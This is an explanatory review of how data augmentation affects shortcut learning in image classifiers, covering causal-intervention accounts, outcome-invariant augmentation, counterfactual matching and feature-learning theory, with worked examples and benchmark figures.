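# Data augmentation and shortcut learning: does it steer models away from spurious and high-frequency cues?

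## Shortcuts, augmentation and the three explanations

Data augmentation is the practice of training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples, usually keeping the original labels. For example, a photograph of a cow can be mirrored, cropped or shifted in colour and still be labelled "cow". The technique is popular because it raises accuracy with little effort. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) cites gains of 5 to 10% from random crops of up to four pixels. Researchers have also asked whether augmentation steers a model away from cues that happen to predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere.

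The usual example of such a cue is grass. Most photographs of cows show pasture, so a model can score well by detecting grass and learn little about cows. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues presented this as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), with cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The evidence behind it is fairly slight. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows the output of a commercial labelling service for three photographs. The service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach did not include cows.

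The main experiment in that paper provides stronger evidence. It used pictures from camera traps, which stay at one location, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. A classifier got 19.06% of pictures wrong at locations it had seen in training and 41.04% wrong at new ones. Its training already included random crops, flips and colour distortion, so ordinary augmentation did not close the gap. These two figures don't show how much wider the gap would have been without it.

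### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and core features

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when people use the model. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on. If cows usually appear on grass in a dataset, grass is spuriously correlated with the label "cow", but it is a shortcut only if the model relies on it. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, determines or reflects the label wherever people use the model.

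*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the difference formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label beyond what the core part carries, but in deployment it does not. This definition is a little narrow, because a model can also rely on a cue that adds no information to the core feature, as discussed below.

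Nearly all evidence about shortcuts depends on out-of-distribution test data, which differ systematically from the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three score equally well on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), so accuracy on those images cannot show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

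### Why training on average error keeps the shortcut

Standard training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. A cue that lowers this average is worth using, whatever its origin. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression example that shows how strong the pull can be. A variable X₁ causes the target Y, which equals X₁ plus noise of variance 10. A second variable X₂ is an effect of Y and equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Using X₁ alone, the best predictor has a mean squared error of 10. Using both variables, least squares arrives at

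Ŷ = (1/11)·X₁ + (10/11)·X₂,

and the error drops to about 0.91. Ten elevenths of the weight now sits on a variable whose link to Y may change. If X₂ were stuck at one million in deployment, a case that Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly allow for, the prediction would be off by roughly 900,000. The predictor that uses only X₁ would be unaffected. Nothing in the training data marks it as the better choice.

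Classification works much the same way. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which each feature either agrees or disagrees with the label, independently of the others. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives a feature that agrees with the label in a fraction q of training examples a weight of log(q/(1−q)). A core feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and a background that agrees 95% of the time gets about 2.9. When the two disagree, the model follows the background. A feature's weight is zero only at q = 0.5, when the feature doesn't help predict the label.

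At least in this model, a perfectly reliable core feature does not prevent reliance on the shortcut. When the core feature and the shortcuts all fit the training data without error, gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights to lower its error) moves toward the separator with the widest margin between the classes. Alavi shows that this separator weights each feature in proportion to its magnitude, so a large shortcut can outweigh a small core feature.

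Because these results already assume unlimited data, collecting more examples of the same kind does not help. Geirhos and colleagues likewise point out that, in practice, scaling datasets up by orders of magnitude has not made shortcut opportunities disappear. A trade-off proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) implies that dropping a spurious feature can even reduce accuracy on familiar data. The problem also extends beyond older image classifiers. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are still prone to relying on the background when the object is missing or ambiguous.

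### The main families of augmentation

Augmentations differ a great deal in what they alter, and much of the disagreement about how augmentation works comes from generalising across them.

- Cropping and flipping move the object within the frame or mirror it.
- Colour changes shift hue, saturation, brightness or contrast, or turn the picture grey.
- Added noise perturbs every pixel independently, typically with random values from a Gaussian distribution.
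- Mixing combines two examples: Mixup blends two images and their labels in proportion, so the original label does not survive intact.
- Stylisation repaints a picture in the manner of another, which replaces its texture and roughly preserves its outlines.
- Learned policies such as AutoAugment use an automatic search to choose a mixture of simple transformations.
- Adversarial training alters each example by the small change that most raises the model's loss (the error measure that training minimises), and recomputes that change as the model learns.
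- Generated edits use a generative model to replace a background or remove a watermark, often with a second model checking that the edit has not touched the object.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) and *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation* (2025) categorize the field similarly and add methods such as Cutout, which blanks out part of the image.

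Most of these methods are generic and not designed for a particular shortcut. Targeted augmentation is designed to change one suspected shortcut and nothing else, and generated edits are its most flexible form. A dataset may contain several shortcuts, and the coverage of the chosen augmentations is the set of shortcuts they randomise. Earlier theory, as Alavi notes, established that a model depends only on the core feature if its output stays the same under a complete family of valid edits, but real sets of edits are never complete.

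### Older explanations

Three standard explanations of why augmentation helps long predate the study of shortcuts. The simplest is that it supplies more data. Shen and colleagues found some support for this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. They replaced half of the images with one fixed augmented copy of each remaining image, and accuracy was nearly as high as with the full set. But their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the result concerns ordinary accuracy. If augmented copies only added more data of the same kind, the shortcut would still be in the training data.

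Another explanation is regularisation, meaning any pressure on a model toward simpler or smoother solutions. It goes back to Christopher Bishop's 1995 result that training with added noise is equivalent to a known smoothness penalty. Such a penalty does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. Many researchers attribute shortcuts to spurious features being simpler than core ones, in which case a preference for simple solutions could increase reliance on shortcuts. The newer, related flat-minima account links robustness to solutions where small changes in the weights barely change the loss.

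The last of the older explanations is symmetry. A mirrored cow is still a cow, and augmentation teaches the model this so that it doesn't have to be built into the architecture. Shen and colleagues object that even after training with extensive shifts and rescalings, a model's prediction can still change when an unusual image moves by a single pixel, as Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss reported in 2019. They add that Mixup and Cutout work even though they correspond to no natural symmetry. These objections seem fair, but they show only that symmetry is an incomplete explanation. Flips and rotations may still work partly in this way.

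### Spatial frequency

One of the newer explanations relies on spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness varies across an image. Broad shading is low-frequency, while edges and fine texture are high-frequency.

A row of four pixels with brightness 1, 2, 3, 4 forms a smooth ramp, while a row with brightness 1, 4, 1, 4 alternates. Both have an average of 2.5. A Fourier transform splits the variation around that average into waves. For four pixels, there are two waves, a slow one that completes one cycle across the row and a fast one that flips at every pixel. The slow wave accounts for 80% of the ramp's variation (measured as squared deviation from the average), and the fast wave accounts for 20%. In the alternating row, the fast wave accounts for all of the variation.

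Averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour blurs both rows. The ramp becomes 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, which is still a ramp. The alternating row becomes 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and loses its pattern. Blurring an image does the same in two dimensions.

"High-frequency" and "spurious" are different properties, though people often mention them together. The blades of grass in a pasture are high-frequency texture, while the broad green area they form is low-frequency. Both are spurious cues for "cow". The outline of a horn also contains high frequencies, but it is a core feature.

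### Three claims about shortcuts

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) argue in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* that augmentation breaks the correlation between cue and label. Suppose the colour of the landscape predicts the animal. Randomly recolouring the training images imitates an experiment that assigns colours at random. Colour then no longer predicts the species, so using it no longer reduces average error. The argument requires the augmentation to change every feature that depends on the landscape and none that depend on the animal. Ilse and colleagues concede that there is usually no way to check this in real applications.

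Evidence against the claim would be a model that kept using a cue that augmentation had fully randomised, or one that stopped using a cue that was still just as predictive as before. Shen and colleagues report something close to the second. They planted a row of random pixels in the upper half of cat pictures and the lower half of dog pictures, then shifted the row by up to two pixels in each pass through the data. In some of their settings, accuracy on test pictures without the row improved even though the row's position still predicted the class perfectly, so decorrelation cannot fully explain those gains.

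*Augmentation moves the model toward low-frequency or invariant features.* Invariant features are those that the augmentation leaves unchanged. The low-frequency version comes from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), who found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both shift models toward low-frequency features. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while the content of natural images is concentrated in the low ones, so the noise obscures fine detail first and leaves broad shading usable.

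This claim would be in doubt if a model trained with noise stayed as sensitive to high-frequency disturbances as an ordinary one. A model that shifted toward low frequencies but kept its shortcut, for instance by relying on the green area instead of the blades of grass, would be a bigger problem for using the shift to explain how shortcuts are removed. That explanation needs evidence both that the model shifted and that the shortcut lies in the frequencies it stopped using.

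*Augmentation cleans the learned weights of spurious components.* On this view, the network already encodes useful features after ordinary training, but each neuron's weights also contain a small, unwanted mixture of many other directions. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) called the removal of these "dense mixtures" feature purification, and supported the claim with a proof for two-layer networks and experiments on deeper ones. They compare the direction of each neuron's weights before and after the additional training. A small change in direction fits purification. A large change would count against it, as would dense mixtures that remained in a network that had become robust. The claim faces a further test as an explanation of shortcuts, because the model might still detect grass after the mixtures disappeared.

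One of these claims concerns the training data, another the model's sensitivity to its input, and the third its weights. All three could hold for a single augmentation, so evidence for one neither refutes nor establishes the others.

### Who showed what

Secondary accounts have blurred the origins of these claims. In *Towards Understanding How Data Augmentation Works with Imbalanced Data*, Dablain and Chawla (2023) summarize the literature before turning to datasets in which some classes have few examples. According to their summary, Shen and colleagues, inspired by Yin and colleagues, propose that augmentation forces models onto low-frequency features and away from spurious high-frequency ones, Ilse and colleagues propose that it reduces spurious correlation, and Allen-Zhu and Li propose that it purifies weights. The description of Ilse and colleagues is accurate, but those of Shen and colleagues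 and of Allen-Zhu and Li need correcting.

Shen and colleagues make the low-frequency point as an illustration in their introduction. They imagine a cow detector trained on black-and-white pictures, where grass is "essentially a high frequency texture information", and note that smoothing would make the grass harder to learn. Their theorems are about rare features and noise, and none concerns spatial frequency. In the mathematics, "frequency" means how often a feature occurs in the training set. They say that they did not formally prove the case of spurious features and offer only the intuition for a proof. They acknowledge the influence of Allen-Zhu and Li's work, but the preprint does not cite Yin and colleagues.

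Allen-Zhu and Li studied adversarial training. Shen and colleagues remark that this can be seen as a form of augmentation, so Dablain and Chawla's summary has some basis, but a proof about worst-case perturbations does not automatically extend to flips, crops or colour changes. The dense mixtures also differ from a cue such as grass, because they arise from gradient descent, correlate with the average of the training data, and have little effect on any single unaltered example. Allen-Zhu and Li mention the frequency view only as a theory held by others.

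*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) addresses purification by ordinary augmentation more directly. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. Wen and Li argue that augmentation makes the unwanted dense features differ between the two copies, so the network has to match the copies using other features. In their experiments, cropping alone left a mixture of colour features in the weights, and adding colour distortion removed part of that mixture. Because the augmentations create the training task itself in contrastive learning, it is uncertain how far the result carries over to a classifier trained on labelled images of cows.

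## Causal theory: augmentation as a simulated intervention

The claim that augmentation breaks the correlation between cue and label rests on a causal model that Ilse and colleagues developed for domain generalisation. In this problem, a researcher has training data from several domains, such as hospitals, drawing styles or types of landscape, and wants a model that also works on data from a new one.

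### The causal graph

The model has six variables:

- d is the domain, such as pasture or desert.
- y is the label, such as cow or camel.
- c is a hidden confounder, a common cause of domain and label that nobody recorded.
- h_d stands for the image features that the domain causes, such as the colour and texture of the ground.
- h_y stands for the image features that the label causes, such as the animal's shape.
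- x is the image, which some process f produces from both groups of features, so x = f(h_d, h_y).

The causal graph has two chains, c → d → h_d → x and c → y → h_y → x. In the cows and camels example, c could be the climate, since wet regions have pasture and cows while dry regions have sand and camels. Grass and cows appear together because the climate influences both, not because grass determines which animal is present.

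The link between ground and animal follows the path h_d ← d ← c → y. Causal theorists call this a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow pointing into h_d. The path makes h_d and y statistically associated even though h_d has no causal effect on y.

Suppose a coin toss now sets the ground features in each picture. This intervention is usually written do(h_d). The coin replaces the domain as the cause of h_d, which removes the arrow from d to h_d and breaks the path. The ground then carries no information about the animal, while the chain from y through h_y to the image stays intact. Randomised medical trials use the same logic, because a coin decides who gets the drug and a patient's earlier health cannot influence the choice.

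### Intervention-augmentation equivariance

Carrying out the intervention in the world would mean taking cows to the desert and photographing them there. Augmentation works on the finished picture instead, and Ilse and colleagues state when the two come to the same thing. They call the condition intervention-augmentation equivariance:

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

The condition holds if augmenting a picture after the camera takes it (left) gives the same image as altering the domain's features before the camera takes it (right).

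In a linear case, the image is x = A·h_d + B·h_y, where the matrices A and B turn features into pixels. Adding A·ξ to the image, with ξ random, gives A·(h_d + ξ) + B·h_y, the same image that a random change to h_d would have produced. If the noise has a component along B, it also changes the label's features, and the condition fails. Designing the right noise therefore requires some knowledge of A and B, which nobody has for photographs.

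Rotation is a more practical case. Turning a scanned digit by 30 degrees gives nearly the same image as turning the paper before scanning it. If the domains differ only in their angle, rotating the images simulates an intervention on the angle. This has limits, since a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9.

### Cows, camels and hue

In an example dataset of 100 cow pictures and 100 camel pictures, 90 of the cows and 10 of the camels stand on green grass, and the rest stand on sand. An augmentation randomly recolors the ground green or sand-colored, with equal probability, but leaves its texture unchanged.

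| Cue | Cows with the cue | Camels with the cue | Share of cows among pictures with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, original pictures | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Green, hue randomised | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Grass texture, original pictures | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Grass texture, hue randomised | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Before the augmentation, a model that answers "cow" whenever it detects green is right 90% of the time. Afterwards it is right half the time, which is chance. But tinting grass yellow doesn't change its texture, so a model that relies on texture is still right 90% of the time. A model can therefore stop relying on green and still depend on the ground as much as before.

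Partial randomisation weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. If the augmentation recolours only half of the pictures, about 70 cows and 30 camels end up on green ground, so green still predicts the right animal 70% of the time. In Alavi's linear model, this would shrink the weight on green from about 2.2 to 0.85.

The example also assumes that the augmentation recolours only the ground, but ordinary hue changes affect the whole picture, including the animal. If coat colour helps to distinguish cows from camels, these changes damage a feature of the label while leaving the ground's texture, a feature of the domain, intact.

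### Choosing an augmentation by domain accuracy

Since nobody can observe h_d and h_y directly, Ilse and colleagues propose an indirect way to choose among candidate augmentations. If an augmentation randomises the domain's features, a classifier trained on the altered images should have trouble identifying the domain. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the data from the training domains into a training part and a validation part.
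2. For each candidate augmentation, train a classifier to predict the domain from the augmented training images, and record its accuracy on the validation part.
3. Keep the augmentation that gives the lowest domain accuracy, and use it to train the actual model.

The algorithm needs domain labels, but no data from the domain where people will use the model.

Ilse and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle in each domain. In Colored MNIST, from Arjovsky and colleagues, the task is to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same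 kinds of object. The figures below are accuracies on domains the model had not seen.

| Benchmark | Plain training | Selected augmentation | All augmentations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The Colored MNIST result is the most striking because its 74.1% accuracy is close to the 75% maximum achievable from shape alone. Applying every candidate augmentation at once (last column) did worse than plain training on two of the three benchmarks, so adding more augmentation is not a safe default.

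The selected augmentations helped, but these numbers are weaker evidence that domain accuracy was a good way to find them. The method worked as intended on Rotated MNIST, where rotation cut domain accuracy to 64.7%. On Colored MNIST, domain accuracy was close to 50% under every candidate, so the algorithm had almost no basis for ranking them. This was bound to happen, because the two training domains differ only in how often colour and label agree. Colour matches the class that the digit's shape indicates in 70% of images in one domain and 65% in the other, so even a perfect classifier could identify the domain of a single image only 52.5% of the time.

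On PACS, the classifier still identified the drawing style (the domain) with 96 to 97% accuracy whichever augmentation Ilse and colleagues applied, yet accuracy on new styles rose by 7.8 points. A complete break between style and label therefore can't explain the gain. The gain might come from a weaker link between them, or from general benefits of augmentation unrelated to shortcuts.

Colored MNIST also departs from the causal graph. Each image's colour is chosen based on its label, so the label causes the colour and no hidden confounder is needed to explain their correlation. Ilse and colleagues draw a separate graph for this case. Randomising the colour is still the remedy, because it cuts the arrow from label to colour just as it cuts a backdoor path.

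### When low domain accuracy misleads

An augmentation that turned every picture black would reduce domain accuracy to chance, but it would also remove the animal. Low domain accuracy can therefore mean either that the augmentation has randomised the domain's features or that it has destroyed both the domain's and the label's features.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases, such as the cow example. The ideal augmentation would randomise everything about the ground, including its texture, and leave the animal untouched. A domain classifier could still recognise the cow and predict "pasture", which would be correct 90% of the time. An augmentation that also blurred the animal beyond recognition would reduce domain accuracy to 50%, so the algorithm would select it over the ideal one. This bias toward destructive augmentations grows with the strength of the spurious correlation, because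 the label then predicts the domain more accurately.

Ilse and colleagues reply that an augmentation can help without meeting their condition exactly. They built synthetic data with five domain features, so that they knew which features each augmentation altered. Augmentations that altered at least three of the five beat plain training, even when they also altered label features. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that any violation ruins the method, but it doesn't help much in choosing an augmentation for photographs, where nobody can count the domain's features or tell what fraction of them an augmentation alters. In practice, the safeguard is probably that people choose candidates from transformations they already believe preserve the label, and that belief comes from outside the data.

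Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, conclude that robustness is "likely infeasible" without any knowledge of which features are spurious, because nothing in the data distinguishes a feature that causes the label from one that the label causes. They class ordinary rotations, flips and colour distortions as expert knowledge, since choosing one means assuming that orientation or colour should not matter.

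### Outcome-invariant augmentation

Under the equivariance condition, the augmentation must leave the label's features unchanged and change the domain's features. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) works out what each requirement contributes.

Akbar and colleagues consider an outcome Y = f(X) + error, where f is the true causal effect of the input X. A hidden confounder may influence both X and the error, and then plain regression gives a biased estimate of f. An augmentation g is outcome-invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x. They observe that data augmented with such a g have the same distribution as data generated after someone changed the process that produces X. They call this change a soft intervention because it modifies the natural causes of X without replacing them.

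Akbar and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian variables and unlimited data, training with an outcome-invariant augmentation never gives a worse estimate of f than plain training. The estimate is strictly better only if the augmentation perturbs X along its spurious features, meaning those that correlate with the error. They say that choosing such an augmentation may take domain knowledge.

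In the regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y, but least squares puts 10/11 of the weight on X₂, an effect of Y. Adding random noise of variance v to X₂ is outcome-invariant, because X₂ has no influence on Y. The best predictor becomes

Ŷ = ((1 + v)/(11 + v))·X₁ + (10/(11 + v))·X₂.

With v = 9, the two variables get equal weight. With v = 99, the original weights are swapped, and X₂ gets 1/11. If X₂ were stuck at one million, the prediction would be off by about 91,000, compared with roughly 900,000 without augmentation. Only infinitely strong noise removes the reliance on X₂ entirely. Adding noise to a third variable unrelated to Y would change nothing. *The Matching Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about training penalties. Penalizing sensitivity in the wrong direction leaves the nuisance in place, and penalizing it equally in all directions also dampens useful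 features.

Akbar and colleagues also adapt instrumental-variable regression to increase the benefit of a given augmentation. This kind of regression estimates a causal effect from a source of variation that influences the outcome only through the input. The random settings of an augmentation, such as the angle of a rotation, partly fit that description. The method adds a multiple α of the ordinary training error to the instrumental-variable error. In the linear model, this amounts to training against the worst augmentation in a set whose permitted variance is 1/α + 1 times that of the original, or 11 times when α = 0.1.

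Akbar and colleagues' most informative test used a physical device in which a laptop screen displayed three-by-three-pixel images and a photodiode measured the light. A hidden variable controlled two lamps, one shining on the webcam that recorded the images and the other on the photodiode, so the image and the measurement shared a cause. They scored each method from 0 (the true causal effect) to 1 (pure confounding), averaged over 12 datasets. Plain regression scored 0.827. Adding Gaussian noise to the images lowered the score to 0.707, rotations and flips to 0.617, and randomly rearranging the pixels to 0.513.

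The ordering makes sense if the photodiode responds mostly to the total amount of light, which rearranging the pixels does not change. Standard errors were around 0.08, so the gap between plain regression and pixel rearrangement is clear, but some of the smaller gaps are not. The worst-case method improved the result for Gaussian noise, to 0.639 in its best version, but its averages for the other two augmentations were slightly worse than those of simple augmentation. Akbar and colleagues' statement that it "dominates" simple augmentation seems too strong for these data.

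For people who do not know which features are spurious, Akbar and colleagues suggest "carpet bombing", applying every available outcome-invariant augmentation in the hope that some work. On the optical device, combining all the augmentations scored 0.513, as good as the best single one. But in the benchmarks of Ilse and colleagues, applying everything at once lowered accuracy on PACS from 67.1% to 58.8%. The two findings are compatible because the guarantee covers only linear models, unlimited data and augmentations that are truly outcome-invariant, and at least one of these conditions must have failed on PACS. Akbar and colleagues leave cases where invariance is approximate or violated to future work, although such cases are probably normal for photographs.

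### Matching pairs

A researcher can require the model to give the same output for an original and its altered copy, instead of training on the copies as extra examples. Bai and colleagues develop this idea as noisy counterfactual matching. A counterfactual pair shows the same object under two conditions that differ only in spurious features, such as one cow on grass and on sand, or one patient imaged by two X-ray machines. Bai and colleagues prove that, under their causal assumptions, the classifier with the best worst-case performance across domains makes the same prediction for both members of a pair.

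For a linear model with weights θ, the requirement is θ·δ = 0, where δ is the difference between the two inputs. If a pair changes the ground from grass to sand, the contributions of colour and texture must cancel, but either may still have a large weight. These weights are harmless as long as colour and texture always change together, but the model fails when one changes without the other. A second pair that changes only the colour forces both weights to zero. In general, the method needs one clean pair for each independent spurious feature. In a simulation with 100 input dimensions and 20 spurious features, 20 clean pairs were enough to match a model trained directly on the test domain.

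Real pairs always differ in more than the spurious features. An edit that replaces the ground, for example, also alters a few pixels of the cow. Bai and colleagues therefore keep only the r strongest directions among the differences and make the model ignore those. The model can still use some spurious features if r is too small, and it loses core features as well if r is too large. Their error bound includes both effects, but the right value of r depends on the number of spurious features, which is unknown in practice.

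They tested the method by training a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy rose from 9.3% with plain training to 69.3% with the method. Accuracy on familiar data fell from 85.2% to 74.0%, as it should when a model stops using a cue that works in training. A drop in label accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't by itself show that an augmentation is destructive.

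The gain was much smaller on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst, rose from 78.1% to 81.2%. The quality of the pairs had a much larger effect. When Bai and colleagues instead paired each image with its nearest neighbour, worst-group accuracy fell to 52.1%, and with random pairs it fell to 26.9%. These pairs differ in the bird as well as the background, so the method made the model ignore features of the bird.

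## Learning theory: which features gradient descent picks up first

The causal theory describes the best predictor for a given mix of training data, usually assuming unlimited examples. A neural network trained on a finite dataset may learn a different predictor. Gradient descent learns some features sooner than others, and it nearly stops once the network fits every training example, so it may never learn the slower ones. Shen and colleagues argue that augmentation helps by changing the order in which the network learns features.

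One way to sort features is by whether they are good (they predict the label accurately) and easy (they contribute a lot to the gradient, the update that the training data produce at each step).

- *Good and easy:* a cow facing right, if most cows in the training pictures face right.
- *Good and hard:* a cow facing left in the same dataset. It is just as valid a sign of a cow, but few pictures show it, so it contributes little to the gradient.
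- *Bad and easy:* grass, or a strong noise pattern that happens to identify a single picture.

Features that are both bad and hard don't matter, because the network doesn't learn them. Gradient descent first fits the data with easy features, both good and bad. Mirroring the pictures makes left-facing cows common, which turns a hard good feature into an easy one. Varying the grass or the noise from copy to copy makes an easy bad feature hard to learn.

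### The multi-view model

To prove theorems about this idea, Shen and colleagues adapted a simplified dataset that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced to study ensembles of networks. They call it "multi-view" because each class has several appearances, or views. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers.

- One patch holds a true feature, y·v_k. The K features v₁ to v_K are perpendicular directions of length one, and the sign reveals the label. Feature k appears in a fraction ρ_k of the examples (its frequency).
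- One patch holds the dominant noise ξ, a random vector with a length of about σ, which is different for every example.
- The other patches hold weak traces of the features, pointing to the wrong class.

The network is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters w₁ to w_C to every patch:

F(x) = Σ_c Σ_p ψ(w_c·x_p).

The function ψ converts the strength of each filter's match with a patch into a contribution to the output. For matches below 1, ψ grows like the q-th power of the match, with q at least 3. When q = 3, a match of 0.1 contributes a thousandth as much as a match of 1.

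This network can reach perfect training accuracy in two ways. A filter that points along the sum of the true features also classifies new examples correctly. A filter that points along the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, classifies each training example by its noise and is useless on new ones. The second filter works on the training set because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the noise of one example hardly interferes with the noise of another. Accuracy on new examples therefore depends on which filter gradient descent finds.

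### Learning a feature or memorising the noise

The filters start out small and random, with a match of about σ₀ to any given feature. Let g be the match between a filter and feature k. Only the examples that contain this feature push the filter toward it. For q = 3, and ignoring constants, the match grows as

dg/dt = ρ_k·g².

At first g grows slowly, then its growth accelerates sharply. The match takes a time of about 1/(σ₀·ρ_k) to reach 1, which is enough to classify the examples with this feature. A feature twice as common takes half as long.

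Now let h be the match between a filter and the noise in one particular example. Only that example pushes the filter toward its noise, so the factor ρ_k becomes 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. But the noise patch is σ times as long as a feature, which makes h start at σ₀·σ and grow as

dh/dt = (σ²/n)·h².

This match reaches 1 after a time of about n/(σ₀·σ³). For general q, the two times are 1/(σ₀^(q−2)·ρ_k) and n/(σ₀^(q−2)·σ^q). Both contain the same factor of σ₀, so which is shorter depends on how ρ_k compares with σ^q/n. The network learns the feature first if ρ_k is well above σ^q/n, and memorises the examples through their noise first if ρ_k is well below it. In the second case, the loss on those examples falls to nearly zero, and so does the gradient from which the network would have learned the feature.

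With n = 1,000 and σ^q = 50, the threshold is 0.05. Of four features, one appears in 94% of the examples and the other three in 2% each. A perfectly balanced augmentation adds three altered copies of every example, so each feature appears in 25% of the resulting 4,000 examples. The threshold drops to 50/4,000 = 0.0125.

| | Time to learn the common feature | Time to learn a rare feature | Time to memorise an example |
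|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.1 | 50 | 20 |
| Balanced data | 4 | 4 | 80 |

Without augmentation, the network memorises the rare examples at time 20 and never learns their features. With it, the network learns all four features long before it can memorise anything. Augmentation helps here by making rare features more common and by increasing the number of different noise vectors. The calculation ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so the theory couldn't guarantee the outcome for a feature at 0.02 and a threshold of 0.05. It only covers much larger gaps.

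### What the theorems prove

Shen and colleagues prove one theorem for each row of the table. The first assumes that one feature is common and all the others fall far below the threshold. When the network first classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin, it has learned none of the rare features, and it does little better than guess on new examples that contain them. Its test error is therefore at least about half of their combined frequency, which would be about 3% in the example above. In an illustration from Shen and colleagues, the rare features together make up half of the data, so the error is about 25%.

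The other theorem covers training on the balanced data. At the corresponding point in training, the network has learned every feature and its test error is close to zero.

The proofs describe the network only up to this point and don't rule out that it learns the rare features later. Shen and colleagues expect little further progress because the gradients are small by then. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) confirmed this in a similar model, where ordinary training still misses the rare features after far more steps.

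The required dimension is also very high. The informal argument requires d to be much larger than n², which is a million for 1,000 examples. The illustrative parameters are more extreme. They set K = d^0.06, which, taken literally, means that four features would require patches of about ten billion numbers each, while an entire CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Theorems of this kind describe what happens as d grows without limit, and they are better evidence for a mechanism than for the size of its effect in any real network.

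The most important restriction in practice is probably the kind of augmentation the proof uses. Its transformations turn each true feature exactly into another, so that all become equally common. Mirroring does roughly this for left-facing and right-facing cows, but few other augmentations do, and designing one requires knowing the features.

Shen and colleagues also analyse a linear rule that averages all training patches, each multiplied by its label. It learns a feature if ρ_k exceeds σ²/√(nd). With the numbers above, q = 3 and d equal to ten million, this threshold is about 0.00014, so the linear rule would learn the features at 0.02 that the network misses. Memorisation is therefore a problem for nonlinear models at noise levels where linear models still learn the features, so augmentation is useful over a wider range of noise levels. But the weak traces in the background patches point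 to the wrong class, and the linear rule fails if there are enough of them for their sum to outweigh the true feature. The network avoids this because ψ makes weak matches negligible.

### Spurious features

In these theorems, each vector of the dominant noise occurs in only one example, so the noise isn't a shortcut. A shortcut such as grass occurs in many pictures, mostly in one class, and Shen and colleagues only sketch a proof for this case.

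In the sketch, a spurious feature u appears in a fraction ρ₊ of the examples in one class and ρ₋ of those in the other. Examples from the two classes push the filter in opposite directions, so its match with u grows in proportion to the difference ρ₊ − ρ₋. The time needed to learn u is then about 1/(ρ₊ − ρ₋), in the same units as before. (The preprint gives a time that is longer by a factor of n. This appears to be a slip, since the sum over the n examples cancels the 1/n in the average.)

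Suppose grass appears in 80% of cow pictures and 20% of the others. The difference is 0.6, so the network learns grass after about 1.7 units of time, while a core feature with ρ = 0.2 takes 5. If an augmentation adds grass to the other pictures until 70% of them have it, the difference shrinks to 0.1. Grass now takes 10 units, so the network learns the core feature first. Including the constants doubles the times for grass, to 3.3 and 20, but doesn't change the order in either case.

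This is the same broken correlation as in the causal account, described in terms of the learning process. The sketch also implies that partly breaking the correlation may be enough if the network fits the data with core features before it learns the cue. If the core features don't fit some examples, the gradient stays large and the network can still learn the cue later. The pull toward the cue disappears completely only when the difference is zero.

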